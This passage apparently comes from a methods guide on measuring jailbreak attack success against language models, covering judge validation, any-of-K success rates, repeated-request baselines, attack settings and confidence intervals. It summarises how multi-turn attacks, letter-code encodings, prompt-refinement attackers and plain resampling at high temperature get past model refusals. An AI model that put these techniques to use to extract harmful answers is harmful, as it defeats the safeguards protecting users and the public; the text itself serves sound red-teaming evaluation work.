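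The attack in *REPRO* (2026) reached an ASR of 100% according to the judge that guided it, and two other published scoring rubrics gave the same result. *REPRO* nevertheless says that such rescoring cannot put an upper limit on the share of false successes. It recommends using a separate judge that the attacker has never used, together with human labels on a sample.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses one scorer to guide the attack and decide when to stop, and a separate panel of five models from different companies to review every apparent success. A success counts only if at least four of the five confirm it. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one of them confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases, so its votes added almost no information.

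That procedure removes false positives but cannot recover successes the first scorer missed, because the panel never receives them. A safer design also sends the final judge the conversations the scorer marked as failures. The attacker must not receive the final verdicts, or it could optimize against that judge too.

Even a perfect final judge cannot undo the effect of the judge that scored the conversation during the attack (the in-loop judge). Rahman and colleagues point out that a wrong score halfway through can change the attacker's next messages, so a real success might never happen. They suggest running the attack again with a different in-loop judge. If the final judge and the human labels stay the same, the difference between the two runs' results shows how much the choice of in-loop judge affects the attack.

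### A validation plan

The tester should fix the judge's model version, prompt and threshold before validation, and use a final judge that played no part in steering the attack. The judge should score each conversation only once, at the end of the budget if possible, so that errors don't accumulate over repeated verdicts. It may still make more mistakes on long conversations.

The sample for human labelling should contain whole conversations from every combination of target and attack that the tester wants to compare. It needs both positives and negatives according to the judge. Because successes are often rare, it makes sense to label a larger share of the flagged conversations, but then the tester has to weight the labels. Suppose a test has 1,000 conversations, and the judge flags 100 of them:

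| | Flagged: real successes and failures | Not flagged: real successes and failures | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 conversations | 80 and 20 | 45 and 855 | 64% | 2% |
| Labelled sample, 100 from each group | 80 and 20 | 5 and 95 | 94% | 17% |

Both error rates from the sample are badly wrong because the sample contains too few unflagged conversations. Each unflagged conversation in the sample represents nine in the full test, so multiplying the two unflagged counts, 5 and 95, by nine before calculating the rates corrects them.

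*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) applied this kind of weighting to 250 labels from four experimental conditions, with extra samples near the judge's threshold. Using the human labels would have changed the ASRs by −3.4 to +7.2 points, but not the main conclusions. It was necessary to check each condition separately because a judge with a small average error could still have reversed the comparison.

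People who label the conversations should not know the judge's verdict, the target or the attack. Timm and colleagues give a useful example, although they tested fixed prompts with at most one follow-up. Five members of their red team first labelled ten replies together to settle the criteria, then labelled 600 from four models. A second person independently labelled 20% of the sample, and agreement was high.

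The evaluator disagreed with the human labels on 84 replies. Reviewers re-examined these without seeing either verdict and changed the human label in 18 cases. All five GPT-5.5 replies that the first labellers had called jailbreaks turned out not to be jailbreaks. After the review, the evaluator's false positive rate was 2.3% and its miss rate was 23.6%.

These figures may still be too favourable to the evaluator. Reviewing only disagreements can correct labels that count against the evaluator, but it cannot find cases where the person and the evaluator made the same mistake, so a tester should relabel a random sample of the agreements too. Timm and colleagues also balanced 400 of the 600 replies by the evaluator's verdict and calculated the error rates directly from the counts. If unflagged replies were more common in the full test than in this sample, the evaluator's real FPR was probably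 lower and its miss rate higher.

Results for each target or type of harm need enough labels of their own. The evaluator made no false positives on 20 harmless biology replies, but the 95% interval for its false positive rate (FPR) extends to 16%. It also made no errors on 100 replies from Claude Opus 4.7, where the interval for its error rate extends only to 3.7%. When the ASR is low, Lee and colleagues' method usually puts more of the labelling effort into attacks that really failed, because uncertainty about the FPR has the larger effect on the corrected rate.

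The final interval should reflect uncertainty from both the limited number of goals and the judge's estimated error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a judge of scientific reviews with a bootstrap, a method that repeats the calculation on resampled data. In a jailbreak test, each repetition would draw goals at random, allowing repeats and keeping all conversations on one goal together. It would then resample the human labels within each sampling group, recalculate the weighted error rates, and apply the correction. The interval is the middle 95% of the corrected success rates from 10,000 repetitions.

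To compare two targets, the program should calculate the difference between their corrected rates in every repetition. If the interval for that difference includes zero, the test has not shown which target is safer, even if the raw ASRs are far apart. More human labels will narrow the interval if it is wide mainly because of uncertainty about the judge, but they will help little if the test has too few goals.

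## Counting success over one attempt or several

Even if every verdict is correct, a tester who runs several attempts on each goal can turn the same verdicts into very different success rates. Take a small test of four goals, with two settings of one attack and three attempts per setting:

| Goal | Successes with setting A | Successes with setting B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
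| 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With either setting, 4 of the 12 attempts succeed, and at least one attempt succeeds on 2 of the 4 goals. Combining the two settings raises this to 3 of the 4 goals. A tester could therefore report a success rate of 33%, 50% or 75%.

| Rate | Value | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt rate: the chance that one attempt on a goal succeeds, averaged over goals | 33% | How often one try with this attack works |
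| Any-of-K rate: the share of goals for which at least one of K attempts succeeds | 50% (K = 3) | How many goals someone with K tries would achieve |
| Union over settings: the share of goals that at least one setting achieves | 75% | How many goals are within reach of someone who uses every setting tested |

Published multi-turn results mix single-attempt rates with rates over several attempts. *SEMA*, by Feng and colleagues, points out that ActorAttack makes three separate attempts per goal by default and that X-Teaming's released code tries ten strategies. The published figures for these two attacks are therefore any-of-3 and any-of-10 rates, and an equally good attack will look worse beside them if it is measured on a single attempt. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024), an early study of an automated multi-turn attacker, avoids this problem by reporting both the single-attempt and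 the any-of-10 rate.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

For a single goal, let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that all K attempts fail is the product of K identical factors:

```
P(all K attempts fail)       = (1 − p) × (1 − p) × … × (1 − p) = (1 − p)^K
P(at least one succeeds)     = 1 − (1 − p)^K
```

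Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, even though its chance on each attempt stays at 1%.

For a set of goals, the tester has to apply the formula to each goal and then average the results. Putting the average *p* into the formula gives the wrong answer whenever some goals are easier than others. All three sets of goals below have a single-attempt rate of 10%:

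| Goals | Any-of-10 rate |
|---|---|
| Every goal has p = 0.1 | 65% |
| Half have p = 0 and half have p = 0.2 | 45% |
| One in ten has p = 1 and the rest have p = 0 | 10% |

Extra attempts don't help with goals that the attacker can never achieve, and they help little with goals that it has probably achieved already. The formula with the average *p* therefore gives an upper limit, which the true rate reaches only if all goals are equally hard. A single-attempt rate of 10% is consistent with ten attempts achieving anywhere from 10% to 65% of the goals.

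Real goals differ greatly in how likely each attempt is to succeed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed repeated single-prompt attacks on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 with 159 HarmBench goals. On each goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average over all goals shrank much more slowly, because a few goals had a tiny chance of success and stayed unachieved after a great many attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, on which the attack achieved every goal within its budget of attempts.

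The effect may also be visible in small studies. In the Vicuna-7B experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception's success rate rose from 32% with one reply per goal to 66% with five. If every goal had *p* = 0.32, the rate with five replies would have been 85%. Some of the shortfall could be chance, but differences in *p* between goals would produce the same pattern.

When goals differ in difficulty, the ranking of two attacks can also reverse with more attempts. An attack that always works on 30% of goals and never on the rest has a 30% success rate however many attempts it gets. One that works 10% of the time on every goal has a 10% success rate with one attempt and 65% with ten. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found this kind of reversal with GPT-4.1-mini as the target. An attack that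 only changes letters and capitalization at random was less successful with one attempt than a model trained to write adversarial text, but more successful by the fifteenth.

### Estimating the rate from a limited number of attempts

A tester who has run *n* attempts on a goal, of which *c* succeeded, can estimate the any-of-K rate for any K up to *n*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of K attempts that contain at least one success:

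```
estimate for one goal = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for K = 10 is 76%. Using the observed rate of 10% as p in 1 − (1 − p)^K gives 65%, and this shortcut underestimates the success rate on average. Averaging the estimates over all goals at each K up to *n* gives a curve without any new attempts.

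No such estimate exists when K is larger than *n*, so the tester has to extrapolate. Using each goal's observed rate gives too low a figure here too. A goal with *p* = 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. Its predicted success rate over 1,000 attempts would then be zero, although at least one of those attempts would almost certainly succeed. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the any-of-1,000 rate for three single-prompt attacks on two models. Predictions from the observed rates were off by 12.0 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for their own method, which fits a smooth distribution to the goals' success chances.

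In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the shape of that distribution. Feng and colleagues' method implies that the share of unachieved goals follows a power law, so each doubling of attempts cuts the share by the same factor. In Biroli's model, that factor changes as attempts accumulate, and a model fitted to at most 100 attempts predicted results for 10,000. Neither study tested multi-turn attacks, so testers should label any extrapolated rate as a forecast and publish the largest K they ran.

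### Attempts that are not independent

The formula overstates the any-of-K rate if the attempts share something that affects their success. Biroli separates two budgets, the number of altered versions of a prompt, N, and the number of replies to each version, M. If version *a* succeeds with chance pₐ per reply, the rate for one goal is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − [ average over versions of (1 − pₐ)^M ]^N
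```

Suppose half of the possible versions of an attack never work and the other half work 20% of the time. With ten queries, an attacker who tries ten random versions once each succeeds 65% of the time. An attacker who tries one random version ten times succeeds only 45% of the time, because all ten queries are wasted if that version never works.

Ten retries from the fourth turn of a conversation share the same first three turns, whereas ten restarts each get a new opening. Ten retries therefore don't count as ten independent attempts, even though they may use just as many queries. Turns are even less independent, since each one builds on the last. For this reason, Feng and colleagues use separate symbols for the turn limit and the number of attempts in *SEMA-Auto*. *MJ* (2026), a study on training multi-turn attackers, reports one curve for conversations of one to five turns and another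 for one to five conversations of up to five turns. Publishing both curves lets readers see whether an attack gains more from longer conversations or from starting again.

How the attempts were arranged may also have helped DeepInception overtake the rewording attack in Nguyen and colleagues' second comparison. In that comparison, the rewording attack's five prompts all came from one starting point, while DeepInception's five replies were separate answers to one prompt.

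Some attackers learn from one attempt to the next, so *p* changes as well. The tester then can't calculate the any-of-K rate from a single-attempt rate and has to run the whole sequence of attempts, several times if possible.

### Any of 392 replies against one

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat because one attack got 392 replies per goal and the other got one. In that comparison, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, an established attack. Generation Exploitation sends the plain request and varies the target's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. It collected 8 replies under each of 49 settings for every goal. GCG optimized text to add to the request over 500 steps, but the target then gave only one reply per goal.

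If every goal had the same chance of success, a rate of 0.56% per reply would be enough to achieve 89% of goals in 392 replies each. The comparison therefore does not show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 versions of its text worked, since its 500 steps had produced enough versions.

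An any-of-K rate also assumes that the attacker can recognize the one good reply among K. Huang and colleagues used a separate scoring model to pick one of the 392 replies and sent only that one to the judge. When Chouldechova and colleagues applied the judge to all the replies, the success rate was only modestly higher, so the assumption made little difference in this case. It could matter more for a goal such as working code or a chemical procedure, where an attacker without expertise may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one.

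Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether sampling settings mattered by collecting 49 replies to every request under every setting. On the 13B model, the single-reply success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which becomes a large chance over 49 replies. Most of the gain came from applying an any-of-K count to varied replies, and little came from settings that made a single reply more dangerous.

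### What plain repetition can achieve

These results raise the question of whether an elaborate jailbreak does better than asking the same question many times. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large study of jailbreaks and sent each one, unchanged, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and many of the others were below 60%. That study had compared its jailbreaks with plain requests that got one reply each and succeeded 31% of the time.

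Different judges scored the 83% and 88% results, so the 5-point gap between them means little. The results at temperature 2.0 apply only to attackers who can change that setting. When Chouldechova and colleagues reread the political requests among the 160, they found that some were not clearly harmful. Despite these limits, a jailbreak allowed 50 tries should still be compared with a baseline allowed the same number.

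In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, unchanged, 100 times each. With one reply per request, none of their three judging methods had found a single success. With 100 replies, the results were:

| How success was judged | Share of goals with a success in 100 replies |
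|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Around half of the requests eventually produced a harmful answer without any jailbreak, although the target had refused each of them once. A test with one reply per goal would have reported perfect safety. The 100% figure overstates success, because some replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent text with a few words from the request. A judge's false positives accumulate over samples just as they do over turns, so the judge has to be more accurate for an any-of-100 rate than for a single-attempt rate. Nguyen and colleagues describe a researcher's reading as subjective, but it agreed well with the strictest judge on the cases that judge had counted as successes.

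### A fair baseline for a multi-turn attack

A multi-turn attack gets many chances to succeed, so the natural comparison is with single-turn requests that get the same number of queries. If the attack may use 30 queries per goal, including retries and restarts, the baseline sends the plain request up to 30 times, each in a new conversation. The target's temperature and system prompt, the judge and the stopping rule should be the same for both. The tester also needs the success rate of one plain request, which separates the effect of repetition from the effect of the attack:

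| Test | Queries per goal | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, once | 1 | 3% |
| Plain request, repeated | up to 30 | 25% |
| Multi-turn attack | up to 30 | 60% |

In this example, the attack seems to add 57 percentage points if the tester compares it with a single request. Repetition accounts for 22 of those points, and the attack adds the other 35. If repeated requests had reached 58%, the conversation would have added almost nothing, and a defence that limits repeated requests might have been more useful than one that analyses the conversation.

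Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a stronger baseline that makes a small random change to the request on each attempt. Varied requests are less likely to all fail, for the reason given in the two-budget example. This baseline is also a fairer comparison for an attacker that writes its messages with some randomness, because it separates the benefit of varied wording from that of building up a conversation.

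Even with the same number of queries, the multi-turn attack uses more computing power than plain requests do. In the earlier budget example, the target processed 23,000 tokens in 13 queries. At 500 tokens for each request and its reply, the same number of tokens would cover 46 plain requests. A tester who wants to know which method uses fewer resources should therefore plot success against tokens or money as well as queries.

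A tester can sometimes show that extra attempts don't fully explain a higher success rate before running the baseline, because the chance of at least one success in K tries can never exceed K times the single-try rate. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), a test of whether models follow custom rules of behaviour, reports that single messages made GPT-4o break a rule in 0.2% of cases. Multi-turn attacks succeeded on 25.1% of the rules, with a success counted if any of five strategies worked. Repeating the single messages would have needed more than 100 tries per rule to reach that rate, or more than 20 for each strategy, so the use of five strategies cannot explain the difference by itself. The limit is less useful when the single-try rate is higher, and the tester then needs to run the baseline.

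### Best, mean and union over attack settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the attacker model's instructions or the number of rounds, and papers often publish only the result from the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that testers should also publish the mean over all combinations and the union, which is the share of goals achieved by at least one combination. They ran PAIR, the prompt-refinement attack described earlier, against Mistral-7B on 100 HarmBench goals. They tested nine combinations, pairing each of three sets of attacker instructions with one, two or three rounds of refinement.

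| Instructions to the attacker | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| Mean of the three | 20% | 40% | 59% |
| Union of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best of the nine settings had a success rate of 69%, which is what an attacker who already knows the best setting would get. The mean over all nine was 39.7%, the expected rate for an attacker who picks a setting at random. At three rounds, the rate was 88% when success with any of the three sets of instructions counted, which describes an attacker who tries all three.

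The mean depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. Two thirds of the settings here allowed fewer than three rounds, which lowered the mean. The mean at three rounds was 59%, so the choice of instructions accounts for only 10 of the 29 points between the best rate and the overall mean. Adding settings that don't work lowers the mean without changing the best rate or the union. A mean is informative only if the settings and their weights reflect what real attackers would choose.

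The paper's second experiment shows why it helps to look at each setting separately. Maple and colleagues tested bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter-for-letter code and then sends the request in that code. Over 36 settings on Mistral-7B, the best rate was 81%, the mean 15.9% and the union 100%. However, by the paper's definition of the settings, the best one left all 26 letters unchanged, so it did not encode the request. The 30 settings that did use a code averaged 6%, and the best of them reached 28%. On this target, encoding the request seems to have made the attack less successful, which neither the best rate nor the union would show.

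Picking the best of many settings also inflates the result, because some settings do well by luck. If ten settings all have a true success rate of 50% and the tester runs each on 100 goals, the best will score about 58% on average, assuming the results are independent. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the best setting's success rate on the goals used to choose it from its rate on new goals. Only the rate on new goals estimates how well the setting would work elsewhere.

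### A union is also a series of repeats

Maple and colleagues interpret the rise from 69% to 88% as evidence that different instructions jailbreak different goals. But an attacker who uses three sets of instructions also gets three attempts at each goal, and if the attacker or the target samples its messages, three runs of the same setting would also achieve more goals than one run. Maple and colleagues ran each setting with a single stream of refinements to exclude this effect from the individual rates, but combining the results of the three settings reintroduces it.

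The published rates don't show whether varying the instructions works better than repeating one. If the appeal to authority always worked on the same 69 goals, three runs would still achieve 69%. If it had a 69% chance on every goal, three runs would achieve 97%. The observed 88% with varied instructions is between these limits, so repetition could have done better, worse or equally well.

The missing control is to run the best setting three times on every goal and count the goals that at least one run achieves. If this any-of-3 rate were 75%, repetition would account for 6 of the 19 points, and using different instructions would account for the other 13. The control should have the same number of attempts and queries as the union. The tester should use a separate set of goals to choose which setting to repeat, so that luck in the choice does not affect the comparison. A multi-turn test that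 combines several attackers or strategies needs the same control.

Zhang and colleagues came close to such a control in MT-JailBench. They compared Crescendo's prompt writer, which follows one fixed strategy, with X-Teaming's, which took a different strategy from a prepared list on every run. Both used X-Teaming's methods for repairing prompts and deciding when to retry. Crescendo's writer sampled at a temperature of 1.2, so its conversations varied between runs even though the strategy did not. Crescendo's writer had a higher success rate after a few runs, and the two ended at about the same rate. A tester can therefore get varied attacks by sampling repeatedly from one strategy, and these can succeed about as often as attacks drawn from a long list of strategies.

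The experiment does not show that the list was useless to X-Teaming, because the two prompt writers differ in more than their strategies. Crescendo's may write better messages, which could make up for a lack of variety. A cleaner test would give X-Teaming's writer one strategy for all its runs and compare them with the same number of runs from its full list. If the two curves match, the list adds nothing beyond extra attempts. If the curve for the single strategy levels off earlier, the remaining goals need a different approach, so the list is worth keeping.

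## Repeating runs and stating the uncertainty

Two equally good attacks will almost never produce identical success curves, and even the same attack run twice on the same target will usually have two different success rates. Before explaining any difference, a tester has to work out how much of it could be chance.

### Where chance enters a conversation

Chance affects a test's result at four points. The goals are a sample from a much larger population of harmful requests, and another list of the same kind might have been easier or harder. The attacker then samples the wording of each message, the target samples each reply, and the judge, if it is a language model, samples its verdict.

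In a conversation, a small early difference affects everything after it. Suppose the attacker opens two runs with the same question about prices, and the target happens to mention wages in one reply and interest rates in the other. A live attacker bases its second message on the target's reply, so the second messages differ too, and the target then answers different questions. By the fifth turn the conversations may have little in common, and one can end in success while the other ends in a refusal. In a replay the attacker's messages stay the same, but the target's replies still drift apart because each one depends on the replies before it.

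Repeated runs can differ even with random sampling turned off. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran single-prompt attacks on Vicuna-7B, which they set to always choose the most likely next token. When they resent 700 prompts unchanged, 6.3% of the replies differed from the originals. These replies typically matched the originals for 448 characters before diverging into different but coherent text. They diverged where two tokens were almost tied, and tiny arithmetic differences caused by how the program had grouped the prompts determined which one the model chose. If each of the ten messages in a five-turn conversation, counting both sides, had a 6.3% chance of diverging, two runs would stay identical to the end only 52% of the time.

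Their judge also gave different scores in 17.6% of 6,474 pairs of calls with the same prompt and a temperature of zero, and different final verdicts in 4.7%. If a judge's scores also steer the attack, a different score can change the rest of the conversation.

### The variance of a success rate

Let a run be one complete application of the test to one goal. For a single-attempt rate this is one attempt, and for an any-of-K rate it is a whole set of K attempts. If a tester makes *m* runs on each of *n* goals, the variance of the average success rate has two parts:

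```
variance = B/n + W/(n × m)

B = variance between goals:          how much the success chance p differs from goal to goal
W = average variance within a goal:  the average of p × (1 − p)
```

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for language model tests in general. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% margin is about twice that. W includes all the randomness from the attacker, target and judge. More runs reduce only the second part, while more goals reduce both.

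Suppose a test has 100 goals, half with a 10% chance of success per run and half with a 70% chance. The average is 40%, and every goal's success rate is 30 points from it, so B = 0.3² = 0.09. The variance within a goal is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the hard goals and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the easy ones, which averages to W = 0.15. With one run per goal, the variance of the measured average is (0.09 + 0.15)/100 = 0.0024, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points.

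| What the claim is about | Standard error, 1 run per goal | Standard error, 5 runs per goal |
|---|---|---|
| New goals of the same kind | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |
| These 100 goals only | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |

The second row leaves out B because a claim about these exact goals does not depend on which goals the tester happened to pick. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the corresponding measures generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who reruns a fixed list of goals after each update may need only the narrower margin, but anyone who claims that a model resists a kind of harm needs the wider one.

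Five runs on each of 100 goals produce 500 results, but these results are not independent. If a goal is unusually easy, all five of its runs will tend to succeed, and repeating them doesn't show how common easy goals are. Treating the results as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of the correct 3.5. Even with unlimited runs on these 100 goals, the correct standard error would not fall below 3.0 points. The simplest way to estimate it is to calculate each goal's success rate, then divide the standard deviation of those 100 rates by the square root of 100.

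Miller also warns against lowering the target's temperature to make results more stable. Suppose that at temperature zero the hard goals in the example never succeed and the easy ones always do. Repeated runs would then agree perfectly, but the success rate would be 50% instead of 40%. The standard error for new goals would be 5.0 points however many runs the tester made, which is larger than the standard error from a single run at the normal temperature.

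### How repeatable attacks are

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured repeatability by running one attack three times on 100 goals, with independent random choices each time. The attack searched for a prompt by combining and altering stock sentences, and it succeeded on about 74% of goals. The correlation between two runs' outcomes on the same goals averaged 0.62, which at that success rate means about 15 of the 100 goals would have a different outcome in a second run. Regrading identical replies gave a correlation of 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack rather than the judge. The 0.93 correlation is between majority verdicts from several gradings, and single verdicts would probably agree less.

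A second attack, in which a language model read each reply and rewrote its prompt, was much less repeatable. It succeeded on 22% of goals, and its runs had an average correlation of 0.30. This attack is closer to a live multi-turn attacker because it reacts to the target, but it also had about a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget, so the reason for the lower correlation is unclear.

These correlations help a tester decide whether to repeat runs. If runs on the same goal are otherwise independent, the correlation between them equals B/(B + W), the share of the variance that comes from differences between goals. Going from one run per goal to five would cut the standard error for new goals by 17% at a correlation of 0.62, and by 34% at 0.30. Estimating the correlation takes more than two runs, because different pairs of runs can give different values. On Llama-2-7B, the first attack's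 three pairs gave 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17.

Some searches vary far more from run to run. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini that could read files and emails containing hidden malicious instructions. It ran two versions of a search program, each with the same five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The ten runs each produced between 0 and 16 findings. One version averaged 1.8 findings (standard deviation 1.3) and the other 4.6 (standard deviation 6.0). The difference of 2.8 is about as large as its standard error of 2.7, so the experiment does not show which version is better.

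A finding in that study is only an alert, and 70% to 90% of the alerts were false. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that averages settled after three or four seeds, but they checked only one ordering of the five seeds. With a standard deviation of 6.0 findings, the average of four seeds has a standard error of 3.0, which is large compared with an average of 4.6.

### Intervals for one success rate

The usual 95% interval takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small tests and for rates near zero, because it uses the observed rate to estimate the uncertainty. If the attack never succeeds in the test, the estimated uncertainty is zero, so the interval includes only a 0% success rate, as if the target were perfectly safe. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Position*, 2025), these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time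 on tests with 100 questions.

The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed one. With an observed rate *p* on *n* goals and z = 1.96, it is:

```
centre      = ( p + z²/(2n) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
half-width  = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

| Successes | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
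| 2 of 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 20 of 50 | 26.4% to 53.6% | 27.6% to 53.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and both take a line or two of code. The Wilson formula assumes one result per goal, so a tester with several runs per goal cannot use the total number of runs as *n*.

A confidence interval calculated from the variation between goals and runs does not account for systematic errors. If the judge is too lenient, adding goals and runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong success rate. The interval also leaves out the effect of anything that stays fixed throughout the test, such as the wording of the attacker's instructions.

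### What zero successes can rule out

If the true success rate is α and the results are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* tries is (1 − α)^n. Rates that make this chance less than 5% are hard to reconcile with the result. Solving (1 − α)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, so zero successes on 100 goals rule out rates above about 3%. The Wilson interval has a slightly higher limit, 3.7%, mainly because it is two-sided and puts only half of the 5% error at the upper end.

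With repeated runs, the limit depends on the claim. Suppose an attack fails in all five runs on each of 100 goals:

| What the claim is about | Evidence | Success rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| One particular goal | 5 runs | Above 45% |
| The average over these 100 goals | 500 runs | Above 0.6% |
| New goals of the same kind | 100 goals | Above 3.0% |

The last limit stays at 3.0% because weaknesses may be concentrated in a few goals. If the attack always worked on 3% of all possible goals and never on the rest, a random list of 100 would include none of the vulnerable goals about 5% of the time, and repeating the runs on that list would not reveal them. The first row matters when a single goal is very dangerous, since five failures on that goal are still consistent with a 40% success rate.

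A tester needs 299 goals without a success to rule out a success rate above 1% for new goals, and 2,995 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. These limits apply only to the attack and budget the tester used, and to successes the judge would recognize.

### Comparing two results

When Zhang and colleagues cut Crescendo's limit from 50 queries to 10, the number of goals it achieved on GPT-4o rose from 118 to 126 out of 159. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two success rates are 67% to 80% and 72% to 85%. If we treat the results as independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 29% of the time.

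The other differences are also small enough to be chance. On the three other targets, the smaller budget changed Crescendo's success rate by +0.8, +0.6 and −3.2 points. On GPT-4o, the rate fell as the query limit rose, from 79.3% with 10 queries to 78.6% with 20 (in a separate experiment) and 74.2% with 50.

Both runs used the same goals, which allows a more sensitive comparison. A paired comparison of single runs looks only at the goals whose outcome changed. If the budget made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. All the splits below would produce the same rise of eight goals:

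| Failure became success | Success became failure | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 3 | 5.7% |
| 15 | 7 | 13% |

This calculation is McNemar's exact test. Readers can't tell from the overall rates which split occurred, and the conclusion depends on it. If Crescendo were about as repeatable as the first attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, about 22 goals would change outcome between two identical runs, as in the last row. Readers can make this comparison themselves if the tester publishes the outcome for each goal.

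Pairing also helps when each goal has several runs. The tester subtracts one target's success rate from the other's on each goal, then calculates the standard error from those differences. Suppose the attack's chances of success are 10% and 70% against target A, as in the earlier example, and 5% and 55% against target B on the same goals, so B is 10 points safer on average.

| Standard error of the difference, 100 goals | 1 run per goal | 5 runs per goal |
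|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Paired | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |

Some goals are easier than others for both targets, and pairing removes the variation this causes. The remaining variation is mostly randomness within goals, which repeated runs can reduce, so the two methods work best together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In an unpaired comparison of single runs, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated runs alone lowered this to about 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

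Runs against the two targets are paired only by goal. Giving a live attacker the same random seed against both targets achieves little, because the conversations diverge as soon as the targets reply differently. Repeated runs on one target should use different seeds, because reusing a seed may produce nearly identical conversations that make the attack look more repeatable than it is.

### Resampling by goal

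Standard error formulas become awkward when the result is an any-of-K rate or includes a correction for judge errors. The bootstrap described earlier handles both cases because it recalculates the whole result from each random draw of goals. To compare two targets, the program should use the same drawn goals for both.

The program must draw each goal with all its runs, because drawing individual runs would treat five runs on one goal as five separate goals. It should not also resample the runs within each drawn goal, because the differences between goals' observed rates already include the randomness of their runs. For a claim about these exact goals, the program instead keeps every goal and resamples only the runs within each one. The resulting interval is somewhat too narrow when there are few runs per goal.

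Some lists also contain groups of related goals, such as five wordings of one request. The program should then draw whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library with routines for paired and grouped data.

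In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for small tests also missed the true rate too often. If a test has no successes, every resample has none either, and the interval contains only zero, so the limits given above for zero successes are a better guide.

### Dividing a fixed budget between goals and repeats

Suppose a tester can afford 500 runs and has as many goals as necessary. With the same mix of easy and hard goals as before, the tester could divide the runs in these ways:

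| Goals × runs per goal | Standard error for new goals | Standard error for these goals only | Standard error of the paired difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 2.2 points | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 × 5 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 × 10 | 4.6 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 × 25 | 6.9 points | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |

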